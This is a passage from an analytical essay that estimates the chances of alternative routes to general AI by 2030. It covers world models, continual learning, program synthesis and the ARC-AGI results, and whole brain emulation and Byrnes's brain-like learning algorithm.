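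*LeWAM* (Fu, Siebert et al., 2026) reports a similar jump that month. Its JEPA also learns to propose promising actions, which raised success from 28.6% to 89.7% on tasks involving a lot of contact with objects and from 10.9% to 46.2% on longer tasks. Results are improving fast, but from a low base and on tasks a toddler could do. None of these planning experiments tests law, mathematics or tasks that take a week. *VJEPA* notes that most such planners make a single prediction with no measure of uncertainty, which is a serious weakness wherever several outcomes are possible.

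Larger video models may help, though the gains from scale have been modest so far. When Assran and colleagues increased their video collection from 2 million clips to 22 million, average accuracy on six recognition tests rose by one point. More than tripling the encoder's size added 1.5 points. The final average was 88.2%, which left little room for improvement. On a harder test, predicting what a cook will do one second later, the same increase in encoder size raised the score from 32.7 to 38.0. The best earlier system had scored 27.6.

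Cadot (2026) reports in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM* that LeCun and Randall Balestriero claimed in October 2026 that a small, well-trained model forms a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times its size. If this holds up, it will support the view that size is a poor substitute for the right training data, though a better picture of the world is only one part of general intelligence.

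LeCun left Meta in November 2025 to found Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI). The company raised $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the investment, according to Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*. Its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, said that AMI is starting with fundamental research and can't release a product in three months, as some start-ups can. This funding is about 0.14% of what the four largest technology companies planned to spend on equipment and buildings in 2026. A new idea can succeed with much less money, but extending it to every subject by 2030 would probably cost far more.

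### World models that generate video

Other laboratories build models that do predict pixels. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, announced in August 2025, turns a written description into a world that a user can move through, rendered at 24 frames a second. The world stays consistent for a few minutes, and the model can reproduce a place as it looked up to about a minute after the user leaves it. DeepMind calls such models a stepping stone to AGI because they could give agents an unlimited number of worlds to practise in.

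DeepMind's SIMA 2 is an agent for video games built on the company's Gemini language model. It succeeded at tasks about twice as often as its predecessor, and it learned some new tasks by trial and error without further human demonstrations, including in worlds generated by Genie 3.

In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained an agent, Dreamer 4, to play the game Minecraft. It learned from recorded play alone and then practised only inside its own world model. It was the first agent to obtain diamonds this way, which takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. It succeeded in only 0.7% of attempts, so the result shows that the method can work over long sequences, but not that it is reliable.

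An agent that practises in a flawed simulation also learns its flaws. *AD-E2E-JEPA* (2026) says it is unclear whether generative models capture physical laws well enough to help with planning, however realistic their output looks. It cites Kang and colleagues (2024), who trained video generators on simulated moving and colliding balls. The generators were accurate for speeds and sizes like those in training but failed outside that range, where they appeared to copy the nearest training example.

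Generating video is also slow. Assran and colleagues adapted Cosmos, Nvidia's video generator, to control their robot arm, but it needed four minutes to choose each movement and never succeeded in picking up and placing an object. In the same laboratory, V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds per movement and succeeded with the cup in 80% of trials and with the box in 50%. Pascale Fung of AMI argued in July 2026 that JEPAs have a structural advantage over generative models, according to Leiphone's *AMI Labs 冯雁：AI 迈向现实世界，世界模型不可或缺*. The robot results support her claim for planning, although Cosmos was not designed for the job. Genie also has an advantage of its own, which is that people as well as agents can use its worlds.

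### The argument for learning from experience

Richard Sutton shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, and David Silver led DeepMind's AlphaGo project. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that a system trained on human data can't go far beyond what people already know, and that developers have used most of the best data. They conclude that future agents should get most of their data by acting and observing the results.

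Such an agent would learn from a continuous stream of events over months or years, whereas today's models handle short, separate conversations. Its rewards would come from measured results, such as a user's resting heart rate or exam marks, instead of someone's opinion of an answer. It could also develop ways of reasoning that people don't use.

Silver and Sutton's main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for mathematics. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated about 100 million more by practising with a proof checker. AlphaProof shows that practice can take a system well past its human examples. But it is equally an example of reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, so its success doesn't favour one programme over the other.

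The new part of the proposal is learning outside such tidy settings. An agent that advises someone on sleep, for example, may wait months to find out whether the advice worked. A good world model would let the agent practise in simulation, so the two programmes complement each other.

### Why models do not keep what they learn

A language model's parameters stay fixed after training. When a user corrects a mistake, the correction is added to the model's input, and the model can use it for the rest of the session. After that, the correction is lost unless software saves a note of it. Bouchard illustrates the disadvantage with AlphaStar, the StarCraft II program. Some top players suspect that its win rate stopped rising because the few hundred players at its level played it repeatedly and learned to beat it, while the program could not adapt.

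Developers could keep adjusting a network's parameters, but those parameters store everything it has learned, and training on new material changes them without protecting the old. Psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen showed this problem, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting, in 1989 with a small network that had learned to add one to a number. When they taught it to add two, it soon lost the earlier sums.

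Networks can also lose the ability to learn. Dohare and colleagues, including Sutton, trained a network on thousands of image-recognition tasks in sequence (*Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, 2024). In one setting, its accuracy fell from 89% on early tasks to 77% on the 2,000th, about the level of a much simpler linear model. Regularly resetting a few of the least-used units prevented the decline. This worked in small networks, and it addresses the loss of learning ability more than forgetting.

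Companies also have practical reasons to keep models fixed. They test a model for safety before release, and a model that changed every day would need constant retesting. Users could teach it bad habits, as they did with Microsoft's chatbot Tay within a day of its release in 2016.

### Attempts to make learning last

The simplest approach is to let the model save notes and read them later. A context of a million tokens holds roughly 750,000 English words, so notes can preserve many facts about a job, but they are worse at preserving skill. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), compares teaching a skill through notes to teaching the saxophone by letting each student try once, sending them away when they make a mistake, and giving the next student written instructions.

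Other researchers update the parameters but try to limit how much the model forgets. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) taught a language model new facts, then retested it on questions it could answer before. Its score fell by 89% after ordinary training, by 71% after a common method that trains a small set of added parameters, and by 11% after their method, which changes only the few memory entries most relevant to the new facts. The model learned just as much with their method. That is a large improvement, but a person can learn a few new facts without losing a tenth of what they knew.

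A model can also write its own training material. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Zweiger, Pari and colleagues rewarded a model for writing notes that improved its answers after it trained on them. After training on its notes about new passages, the model correctly answered 47.0% of questions about them without seeing the text, compared with 33.5% after training on the passages themselves. It gradually forgot earlier passages as it made further updates.

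The company behind the coding tool Cursor has used continuing reinforcement learning on a commercial scale. One of its models suggests a programmer's next edit, and in September 2025 the company described retraining this model several times a day, with users' acceptances and rejections as the reward. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them 28% more often. The model does learn from use, but it was handling more than 400 million requests a day, whereas an employee has to learn from a handful of corrections.

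Silver has since left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that aims to build systems that learn mainly from their own experience. It has raised about a billion dollars and, like AMI, is at the research stage.

These experiments show partial solutions to forgetting, which is more than existed a few years ago. None has combined human learning speed, memory that lasts for months, and the breadth of a large language model.

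### What the advocates predict

LeCun is confident that language models will not reach human-level intelligence, but he is much less specific about when his alternative will. TechCrunch reported in October 2024 that he thought human-level AI might be ten years away. In January 2025 he predicted that something better would replace the current language-model approach in three to five years, a forecast more about which methods researchers will use than about when AGI will arrive. AMI has given no definite date for its first world model, according to The News' *Yann LeCun's 'world model' AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*.

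Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, told Patel in October 2025 that agents lack continual learning, among other things, and that fixing their weaknesses would take about a decade. He does not support Silver and Sutton's alternative, because he thinks reinforcement learning extracts very little information from each attempt.

| Person | What the estimate covers | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
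| LeCun (2024) | Human-level AI | Perhaps ten years |
| Sutton (2015) | Human-level AI | 25% by 2030, 50% by 2040, 10% never |
| Silver and Sutton (2025) | Agents that learn from experience | No date |
| Karpathy (2025) | Agents that can work like an employee | About ten years |
| Patel (2025) | AI that learns any white-collar job as easily as a person | 50% by 2032 |
| Bouchard (2025) | AGI by any method | Well under 0.1% by the end of 2032 |

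Most of these people criticise today's language models, but apart from Bouchard they expect human-level abilities within about ten to twenty-five years of their forecasts. None of them puts the chance of such abilities by 2030 above 50%. Only Sutton among them gave a probability for 2030 itself, and he did so before large language models existed.

Bouchard accepts the case against language models and draws no conclusion about a successor. Bouchard holds that nobody knows when researchers will solve the problem of learning from video. That is a good argument against a confident date, but it doesn't support a probability as low as 0.1%, since a solution might come soon.

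### Could the leading laboratories absorb these methods?

Even if critics are right about what language models lack, the companies that already build them could be the ones to add it, because the methods combine easily. Assran and colleagues connected V-JEPA 2 to a language model, and the combination achieved the best results among models of its size on several tests of answering questions about videos. SIMA 2 connects Gemini to a generated world, and both of the forgetting experiments on facts and passages used language models. If someone finds a good way to make learning last, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can adopt it within months and apply it to models already trained in law, medicine and programming. A company that starts from video or from trial and error would still have to train its models in those subjects.

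Laboratories might also reach the same ability with cruder methods. Notes, long contexts and frequent retraining could be enough for most office jobs, even if the system never learns as a person does. As a small physical example, π0.5, which was trained with language, nearly matched the world-model planner on the cup task. But agents are unreliable on long, messy work, which suggests that these substitutes are not yet good enough.

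In a December 2025 essay, Patel predicted that AI laboratories would soon release early versions of continual learning, but that human-level learning on the job could take another five to ten years.

### The chance of success by 2030

World models rate "very low" as an independent route to general intelligence. Researchers would have to extend planning from seconds to days, and then apply it to subjects such as law and mathematics that a camera cannot record. If the first step has a 15% chance of success by 2030, and the second has a 15% chance given the first, the overall chance is about 2%. Someone more impressed by the gains of 2026 might give each step 30%, which still yields only 9%.

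Lasting learning is closer, because the experiments already work on language models and every large laboratory has a commercial reason to pursue it. Patel's 50% by 2032 might correspond to about 30% by 2030. If lasting learning were enough to complete a general intelligence by then in half of those cases, the chance would be 15%. Most of that 15% comes from laboratories adding the ability to an existing language model, so it overlaps heavily with the estimates for reinforcement learning and automated research. Systems that learn mainly from their own experience, with little human data, might account for a fifth of it, or 3%, so that programme rates "low" at best.

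## Program synthesis and neuro-symbolic systems

François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, agrees that language models need far too much data to learn something new. He wants AI systems to learn by program synthesis rather than from video or continuous experience. In program synthesis, a system solves a problem by searching for a short program that reproduces the given examples. In Chollet's version, a neural network guides the search. This makes it a neuro-symbolic system, one that combines a neural network with explicit rules, code or logic.

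### Intelligence as efficiency

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) argues that skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can bring a chess program to almost any level of skill by giving it enough practice games. Its proposed measure is roughly the difficulty of generalising to a new task, divided by the sum of the system's starting knowledge and the experience it needed. If two systems with the same starting knowledge reach the same skill, one after 10 games and the other after 10,000, the first is far more intelligent by this measure.

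A neural network usually needs many examples to learn a rule, whereas program synthesis can use two or three to find a short program that expresses the rule exactly. That is its main attraction for anyone who accepts Chollet's measure.

### A puzzle worked by hand

In this invented puzzle, each number is a colour, with 0 for black, and a slash separates the two rows of a grid.

| | Input | Output |
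|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 1 0 / 2 0 | 0 1 / 0 2 |
| Example 2 | 1 1 / 0 2 | 1 0 / 2 2 |
| Test | 0 1 / 2 2 | ? |

Suppose the system has four operations: flip left to right, flip top to bottom, rotate by 180 degrees, and swap colours 1 and 2. It tries single operations first, then pairs.

| Candidate program | Example 1 | Example 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Flip top to bottom | 2 0 / 1 0 (wrong) | – |
| Rotate | 0 2 / 0 1 (wrong) | – |
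| Swap colours | 2 0 / 1 0 (wrong) | – |
| Flip left to right | 0 1 / 0 2 (right) | 1 1 / 2 0 (wrong) |
| Rotate, then swap colours | 0 1 / 0 2 (right) | 1 0 / 2 2 (right) |

Of the 20 programs with one or two steps, only the two that combine rotating and swapping, in either order, reproduce both examples. Rotating the test grid gives 2 2 / 1 0, and swapping then gives the answer, 1 1 / 2 0. A program that stored the two examples would also reproduce them but would have no answer for the test grid, so search methods favour short programs.

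Program synthesis is difficult because there are so many candidate programs. Choosing from 100 operations at each of six steps gives a trillion possible programs. A neural network that picks the five most promising operations at each step cuts this to 15,625. But this method depends heavily on the network's accuracy. If the right operation is among its five 90% of the time at each step, the right program is among the 15,625 only 53% of the time.

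### The wider neuro-symbolic case

Gary Marcus has argued since the 1990s that neural networks do not reliably learn rules that hold for every case. He once trained a small network to copy binary numbers but showed it only even ones, which end in 0. The network failed on odd numbers, although a person would have grasped the rule at once. Today's models copy numbers easily, but Marcus claims that they still fail in the same way when a problem is unlike their training data, and that AI needs explicit symbols and rules as well as networks.

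DeepMind's AlphaGeometry (2024) combines a symbolic engine with a language model to solve geometry problems. The engine lists everything it can deduce from a problem's premises. If the required conclusion is not on the list, the language model proposes an extra point or line and the engine tries again. On 30 olympiad problems, the engine solved 14 alone and 25 with the language model. Because the engine accepts only valid steps, bad suggestions waste time but cannot produce a false proof. AlphaProof similarly relies on a proof checker to reject invalid steps.

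In *Generative AI vs. AGI*, Goertzel (2023) argued that incremental improvements to language models would not produce human-level AGI with any realistic amount of computing power, though the models could be significant parts of a larger system. Some of his evidence is now out of date. For example, he listed limited multi-step reasoning as a weakness of mid-2023 models, and reasoning training has since greatly reduced it.

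Formal checkers also work only on formal problems, so these systems run into the same obstacle as reinforcement learning on checkable tasks.

### ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, to test whether AI can handle problems it has not seen before. Its tasks resemble the puzzle above, with grids of up to 30 by 30 cells and ten colours. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people take about 30 seconds per task on ARC-AGI-1 and about 300 seconds on ARC-AGI-2, its harder successor from March 2025. Chollet co-founded the foundation, which runs the tests and an annual contest. The table shows how the leading methods changed. Its scores come from different sets of hidden tasks, so small differences mean little.

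| Test | Date | System | Method | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2020 | Contest winner | Brute-force program search | About 20% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2024 | Best contest entry | Test-time training | 55.5% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | December 2024 | OpenAI's o3 | Reasoning model | 76% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | Best model | Reasoning model | About 3% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | November 2025 | NVARC, contest winner | Test-time training | 24% |
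| ARC-AGI-2 | December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Reasoning model | 37.6% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | December 2025 | Poetiq, using Gemini 3 Pro | Refinement loop | 54% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | July 2026 | Best model | Reasoning model | Above 90% |

Program search over hand-written operations led for the first few years. Test-time training came next, in which a network trains briefly on each new task's examples before it answers. Language models with pretraining alone did badly throughout, and *ARC-AGI-3* reports that they still did in March 2026. So Chollet was right that pretraining alone would not let a model adapt to novelty. The broader claim that language models cannot adapt at all became hard to defend after o3 succeeded.

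A refinement loop proposes a solution, checks it against the examples and uses the errors to propose a better one. According to ARC Prize (2025), Poetiq's loop raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54%, at nearly forty times the cost per task. Another system, SOAR, was closer to Chollet's own programme. Its language model searches for programs and then trains on the record of its searches, which brought its score to 52% on ARC-AGI-1. By 2025, the most successful program searches relied on language models to suggest the programs.

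Some researchers still use search without a neural network. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes a purely symbolic system that scored 13.33% on ARC-AGI-2's public tasks at a cost of $0.000035 per task. Combined with NVARC's network, it scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard, which suggests that the two methods solve partly different puzzles. Frontier models now score far higher than the combined system.

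Part of those models' scores may come from practice on similar puzzles. When the foundation tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning used the correct ARC numbering for colours, although the prompt had not included it. A developer can also generate millions of similar puzzles, check the answers automatically and train on the successful attempts. The foundation believes that something like this happened, by accident or by design, but does not know how much it raised scores. This matters a lot on Chollet's measure, which counts such practice as experience.

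### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the static puzzles of earlier versions with 135 small games on a 64-by-64 grid. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The hidden games are designed to differ from the public ones. Ten people tried each game, and at least two of them finished it on their first attempt.

The score depends on how many actions a player takes compared with a typical successful human. For each completed level, the score is roughly (human actions ÷ AI actions)², so an AI that needs twice as many actions as the human gets 25%. Later levels count for more.

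Simple methods did best in a small preview contest in 2025. The winner scored 12.58% with a small network that learned which actions would change the screen, and the runner-up built a map of the states it had visited. Both systems explored widely so that they might find a winning sequence by chance. At the full release, the best frontier model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%.

Less than six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% on a harness with OpenAI's own memory features. A harness is the software that passes the game to the model and returns its moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference:

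| | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| What the model keeps between moves | Notes it chooses to write | Its hidden reasoning as well |
| Astra's best score | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Cost of that run | About $26,000 | About $19,000 |

OpenAI had complained about the standard harness in July. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Bigio and Sanders write that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record grew too long. The model had to work out the game again each turn. Keeping the reasoning, and summarising old messages instead of deleting them, raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

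OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but its argument is good. People who play these games remember what they were thinking a moment ago. The two settings are also general features of OpenAI's products, unlike software written specially for ARC. The foundation had reason to distrust such software, because one harness of this kind raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on one game and left it at 0% on another.

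The standard harness is still the right one for comparing companies or tracking progress. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compare Astra's 99.9% on the provider's harness with Sol's 7.8% on the standard one. The fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% on the standard harness, which is still a very large gain. TNW also notes that Astra scored 96.7% on the provider's harness with reasoning set to "none", 34 points more than at maximum reasoning on the standard harness, so remembering earlier work mattered more in these games than thinking longer about each move.

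On the provider's harness at maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected AI to need many more actions than people even when it solved a game. Astra cost over $300 per game, compared with about $13 for a human tester, though the test does not measure cost.

ARC Prize calls the result "meaningful progress towards generalization" but says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, which most real work lacks. The action count also leaves out everything Astra learned in training, so matching people on it does not show that Astra learns as efficiently as they do by Chollet's full definition.

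### What Chollet and Marcus now expect

*Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) repeats Chollet's remark that OpenAI had set AGI back by five to ten years, but he made it in 2024, before reasoning models. In 2025 he shortened his forecast for AGI from about ten years to about five. Summify's automatic summary of a later interview gives his prediction as AGI by 2030, around the time of ARC-AGI-6 or 7, possibly with a codebase of under 10,000 lines. Automatic summaries can omit a speaker's qualifications, so the date is approximate.

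Chollet has not given up his diagnosis. In the same interview he attributed the success of coding agents to rewards that a computer can check, and not necessarily to a greater ability to handle novelty. That view has been harder to defend since Astra. According to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*, Chollet said when ARC-AGI-3 came out that rapid improvement on it would be real progress towards AGI. The improvement that followed was about as rapid as it could have been.

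Marcus has mostly expressed his forecasts as bets. In 2022 he offered Elon Musk a bet that AGI would not arrive by 2029, to be judged by five tests, including cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen and translating published proofs into a form a computer can check. OpenAI's recent mathematical work suggests that AI is close to passing the proof test, if it has not already, but Marcus would lose only if AI passed at least three of the five. In December 2024 he also bet Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, that AI would not manage eight of ten demanding tasks by the end of 2027.

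In July 2025 Marcus argued that o3 and xAI's Grok 4 had accidentally vindicated neuro-symbolic AI, because they did better when they could write and run code. He is partly right, since a program that runs exactly as written is a symbolic tool. But if every model that runs code counts as neuro-symbolic, all the leading laboratories already follow his advice, and his argument is no reason to expect them to fail.

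### A separate programme or a shared method?

Astra's play suggests that frontier models can now do much of what program synthesis systems do. On the standard harness, Astra invented a compact notation for each game's objects, rules and plans. When another set-up let it run code, it wrote programs for each game. For a maze with guards, it wrote a route finder, added code for combat and moving patrols, and checked the code's predictions against what happened on screen. This process is a search for a program that explains the observations, in which a language model proposes the candidates.

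Chollet's more ambitious aim remains separate. His company, Ndea, wants to replace the usual way of training networks with a form of program search that needs far less data. Success would be important because slow learning is one of the best-supported objections to today's models. But the method also needs a way to check each candidate program, and most work, unlike a grid puzzle, does not provide one. Chollet's 2030 forecast is for AGI by any method, so it lends little support to this one.

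Program synthesis as an independent route therefore has a "very low" chance, perhaps 1% to 3%, of producing general intelligence by 2030. Someone who expects Ndea to find a much more efficient way to learn within two years could reasonably give a higher estimate, though the large laboratories could then adopt the discovery too. The first general intelligence is very likely to write and test programs as part of its reasoning, since the leading models already do, but that likelihood is included mostly in the estimates for reinforcement learning and automated research.

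## Brain emulation and brain-like algorithms

Whole brain emulation means simulating a particular brain on a computer in enough detail to reproduce its behaviour. Since the human brain has general intelligence, an accurate enough emulation of one should have it too, and nobody would need to discover what intelligence is or how to train it. But almost nobody thinks emulation is likely to succeed in the near term, because most of the work remains to be done.

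Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks the brain runs a fairly simple learning algorithm. He expects somebody to take the shortcut of finding and running that algorithm without copying any particular brain, and he thinks a small group could do it.

### Scanning a brain

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, reserve "emulation" for models that behave like the original for the same internal reasons. A language model trained on someone's diary would not qualify. It could copy the writer's style, but it would probably invent an answer if asked about a childhood memory the diary leaves out. An emulation would recall the memory or report that it had none.

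To build an emulation, researchers must scan a brain, turn the scan into a working model, and run the model. They begin by chemically preserving a dead brain, cutting it into slices tens of nanometres thick and imaging the slices with electron microscopes. Software traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes, a job known as proofreading. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. This is how far the work had come by autumn 2025:

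| Animal | Neurons | Scanned and traced |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | About ten connectomes, the first in 1986 |
| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | Whole brain scanned, proofreading under way |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | Complete, proofread connectomes |
| Mouse | 70 million | 1 cubic millimetre (0.2% of the brain), mostly not proofread |
| Human | 86 billion | 1 cubic millimetre (under a millionth of the brain), 104 neurons proofread |

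The next mouse projects aim for 10 cubic millimetres, or 2% to 3% of the brain.

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost of mapping a connectome has fallen from about $16,500 per neuron for the first worm connectome to about $100 for recent zebrafish projects. A companion summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), projects about $1 per neuron by 2030.

### From fly to mouse to human

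A mouse has 500 times as many neurons as a fly, and a human has about 1,200 times as many as a mouse. The table applies the fly project's proofreading rate and two prices per neuron to all three brains.

| | Fly | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proofreading, in person-years | 33 | 16,500 | 20 million |
| Cost at $100 per neuron | $14 million | $7 billion | $8.6 trillion |
| Cost at $1 per neuron | $140,000 | $70 million | $86 billion |

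The companion summary uses budgets of $1 billion for a mouse connectome and $100 billion for a human one, which would be enough at about $14 and $1.16 per neuron respectively. Even if the price falls to $1 per neuron by 2030, a human scan would become affordable only that year, which is also the deadline for finishing the whole emulation.

A flat price per neuron probably underestimates the cost of larger brains. The scanned piece of mouse cortex has about 4,400 connections per neuron, compared with roughly 360 in the fly, and mammalian neurons have larger and more complicated shapes. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites an estimate for the mouse that includes $200 million to $300 million for imaging and $7 billion to $21 billion for proofreading, and attributes it to a 2023 Wellcome Trust report. The total comes to between $100 and $300 per neuron.

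According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the newest tracing software makes so few errors that proofreading now costs only about as much as imaging. If that holds for a whole mouse brain, the total cost would fall to roughly $400–600 million, which one large research programme could pay for.

Software does less to shorten the imaging itself. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that imaging a mouse brain would take 80 microscope-years, or 20 machines running for four years. A human brain has 2,400 times the volume, so it would take about 190,000 microscope-years, or about 48,000 of the fastest electron microscopes running for four years. The project would also need to store more than 2 zettabytes (2 billion terabytes) of images, although compression might reduce that about a hundredfold.

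### What simulated animals can and cannot do

Researchers have had the roundworm's wiring diagram for forty years but still cannot reproduce everything the worm does. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, can simulate basic crawling but not learning or the worm's ability to follow a chemical to its source. A 2024 model called BAAIWorm adds simple sensing and moves in a realistic zigzag path.

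A connectome leaves out much of what determines a neuron's behaviour. In one experiment, researchers activated neurons in the worm's head one at a time and measured the effect on the others, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often differed from predictions based on the wiring, because neurons also release chemicals that act on cells they are not connected to.

The fruit fly has given better results. Philip Shiu, who co-wrote the 2025 report, led a team that turned the fly connectome into a working model of more than 127,000 neurons. Each simulated neuron adds up its incoming signals, gradually loses charge, and fires when the total passes a threshold. The team used other researchers' predictions of each neuron's chemical messenger to set whether it excites or inhibits the neurons it connects to. They fitted only one number, the overall strength of a connection, so that activating the fly's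 sugar sensors would drive a neuron that extends the feeding tube. The model's 164 predictions, mostly about feeding and grooming, agreed with experiments on real flies 91% of the time.

That is strong evidence that wiring alone explains a good deal of how simple circuits work. However, these were among the best-understood circuits in the fly. The model's neurons are silent until something stimulates them, whereas a real brain is always active. The model also leaves out most of the chemistry that changes a fly's state, for example when it is hungry, and it has no body (*Notable progress has been made in whole brain emulation*). Other teams have built detailed fly bodies that walk and fly in simulation, but they control them mostly with ordinary artificial networks.

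To fit a better model, researchers would need to record a brain's activity before scanning it. Nobody has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. The largest mouse recordings cover about a million neurons, roughly 1% of the brain, and sample them twice a second, which is too slow to catch individual spikes. For a mouse or a human, researchers would therefore have to work out how most neurons behave from the scan alone, and they don't yet know how to do that.

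Running the model is the least difficult step. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse brain with simplified neurons would take 1 to 2 terabytes of memory, which four to seven of the latest AI chips could hold. Scaled up by number of neurons, a human brain would need roughly 4,000 to 9,000 chips. That is fewer than the 25,000 used to train GPT-4, though moving data between the chips fast enough would be hard. According to the Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations*, researchers have used Japan's Fugaku supercomputer to simulate an entire mouse cortex in fine detail, in a resting state. The simulation cannot be a copy of a particular mouse's cortex, because nobody has scanned a whole one at that level of detail.

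### Forecasts for emulation

People who work on emulation do not expect to emulate a human brain soon. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, from May 2026, says it will happen but is "likely a few decades away". One of the institute's scientists helped write the 2025 report, so the two are not independent. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation.

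In October 2025, the 434 forecasters who had answered Metaculus' *Will human brain emulation be the first successful route* (2016) gave a 1% chance that emulation would be the first route to human-level digital intelligence. A similar Metaculus question, about whether mind uploading will happen before AGI, stood at 0.5% in July 2026, with 92 forecasters.

Both figures concern which method comes first. Metaculus' *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full* (2019) is about when emulation will succeed. In October 2025, the median from 173 forecasters was November 2073, and the displayed range was 2042 to 2207. That range begins more than a decade after 2030.

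AI could speed up the work, as it already has with tracing. But an AI system that could solve the open problems of neuroscience and organise building tens of thousands of microscopes within four years would probably already be a general intelligence. Emulation therefore rates "very low", with a chance of well under 0.1% of producing general intelligence by 2030.

### Byrnes's simple algorithm

An emulation copies an adult brain, including everything its owner has learned. Byrnes's proposal needs only the brain's learning procedure, which a computer could run starting from nothing, as a newborn does. The scan, the proofreading and the 48,000 microscopes would be unnecessary.

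In a 2025 essay on "foom", the old idea that AI might go from unimpressive to superhuman very quickly, he argues that such a procedure exists and is fairly simple. The cortex, the brain's outer layer, has about 100 million similar units, which he thinks run one general learning algorithm. The design has to fit into a genome of about 25,000 genes, which also specifies the rest of the body. Evolution changed little between chimpanzees and humans, yet humans went on to invent farming, science and rockets with no further change to the brain's design.

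Byrnes thinks language models lack this algorithm and will never reach superintelligence, however much developers add to them. He doesn't argue for this belief in the essay, but he does say that language models get nearly all their power from imitating human text, which takes them quickly to the level of existing knowledge but gives them no clear way past it. A brain-like system would have to work everything out for itself. It would look useless for a long time, and by the time it could do anything impressive, its developers would have solved nearly all the hard problems.

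From that point, he expects superintelligence to take between zero and thirty person-years of further research and at most about two calendar years. He also guesses that one gaming graphics card would provide roughly enough computing power for training. If he is right, a small group could build superintelligence with almost no warning, and large laboratories would gain little advantage from their data centres.

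He says the new method will arrive in "probably 5 to 25 years", or between 2030 and 2050. He doubts that anyone will find it in under five years but does not rule it out, noting that language models went from almost nothing in 2018 to GPT-4 in 2023.

### Objections to his argument

Some readers replied that neuroscience is an old field and has not found the algorithm, if there is one. Byrnes himself says that dozens of theories of the cortex contradict one another and that simulations of them are unimpressive. He answers that simple ideas can take a long time to find, as when statisticians were confused about cause and effect for decades before Judea Pearl and others gave them a clear framework. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the algorithm can't exist, but it is no reason to expect that someone will find it by 2030.

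A better reason is that experiments have become cheap. One critic of the essay estimated that a training run with roughly as much computation as a human brain performs in a lifetime cost about $200,000 in 2025 and would cost about $30,000 in 2030. Many more people can now test brain-like ideas at a realistic scale. Even so, this critic thought such considerations alone could not justify more than about a 25% chance within ten years.

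The same critic doubted that the change would be sudden. Researchers would probably find weaker versions of the algorithm first and could combine them with language models to get useful results early. The core of a language model is also simple enough to explain in about thirty pages, yet developers needed years to get from that core to today's systems. Byrnes replies that imitation would interfere with combining the algorithm with a language model. A language model trained on a sentence becomes more likely to repeat it, whereas a person who hears something puzzling asks what it means. This is a real difference, but he has not shown that one system couldn't do both. If it can, the large laboratories would benefit most.

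Another reader, who had modelled other parts of the brain, suspected that the cortex, much like a language model, builds a huge predictive model of the world. The part missing from language models would then be an equivalent of the older structures beneath the cortex, and general intelligence might look like a language model with some additions.

OpenAI's computer-checkable proofs of new mathematical results also count against Byrnes's view that language models can't go beyond existing human knowledge. They weaken his case that a different algorithm is necessary, but don't show whether a better one exists.

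### A list of steps and an undiscovered idea

Emulation and Byrnes's algorithm are both far from working, but they support different kinds of estimate. Emulation has a list of unfinished steps, most of which researchers can measure by the number of microscopes, the cost per neuron or the share of a brain recorded. Anyone who gave human emulation a 10% chance by 2030 would have to explain how each step could be finished in four years. Informed people therefore agree on a very low figure, and would have good reason to raise it if, for example, somebody emulated a mouse brain.

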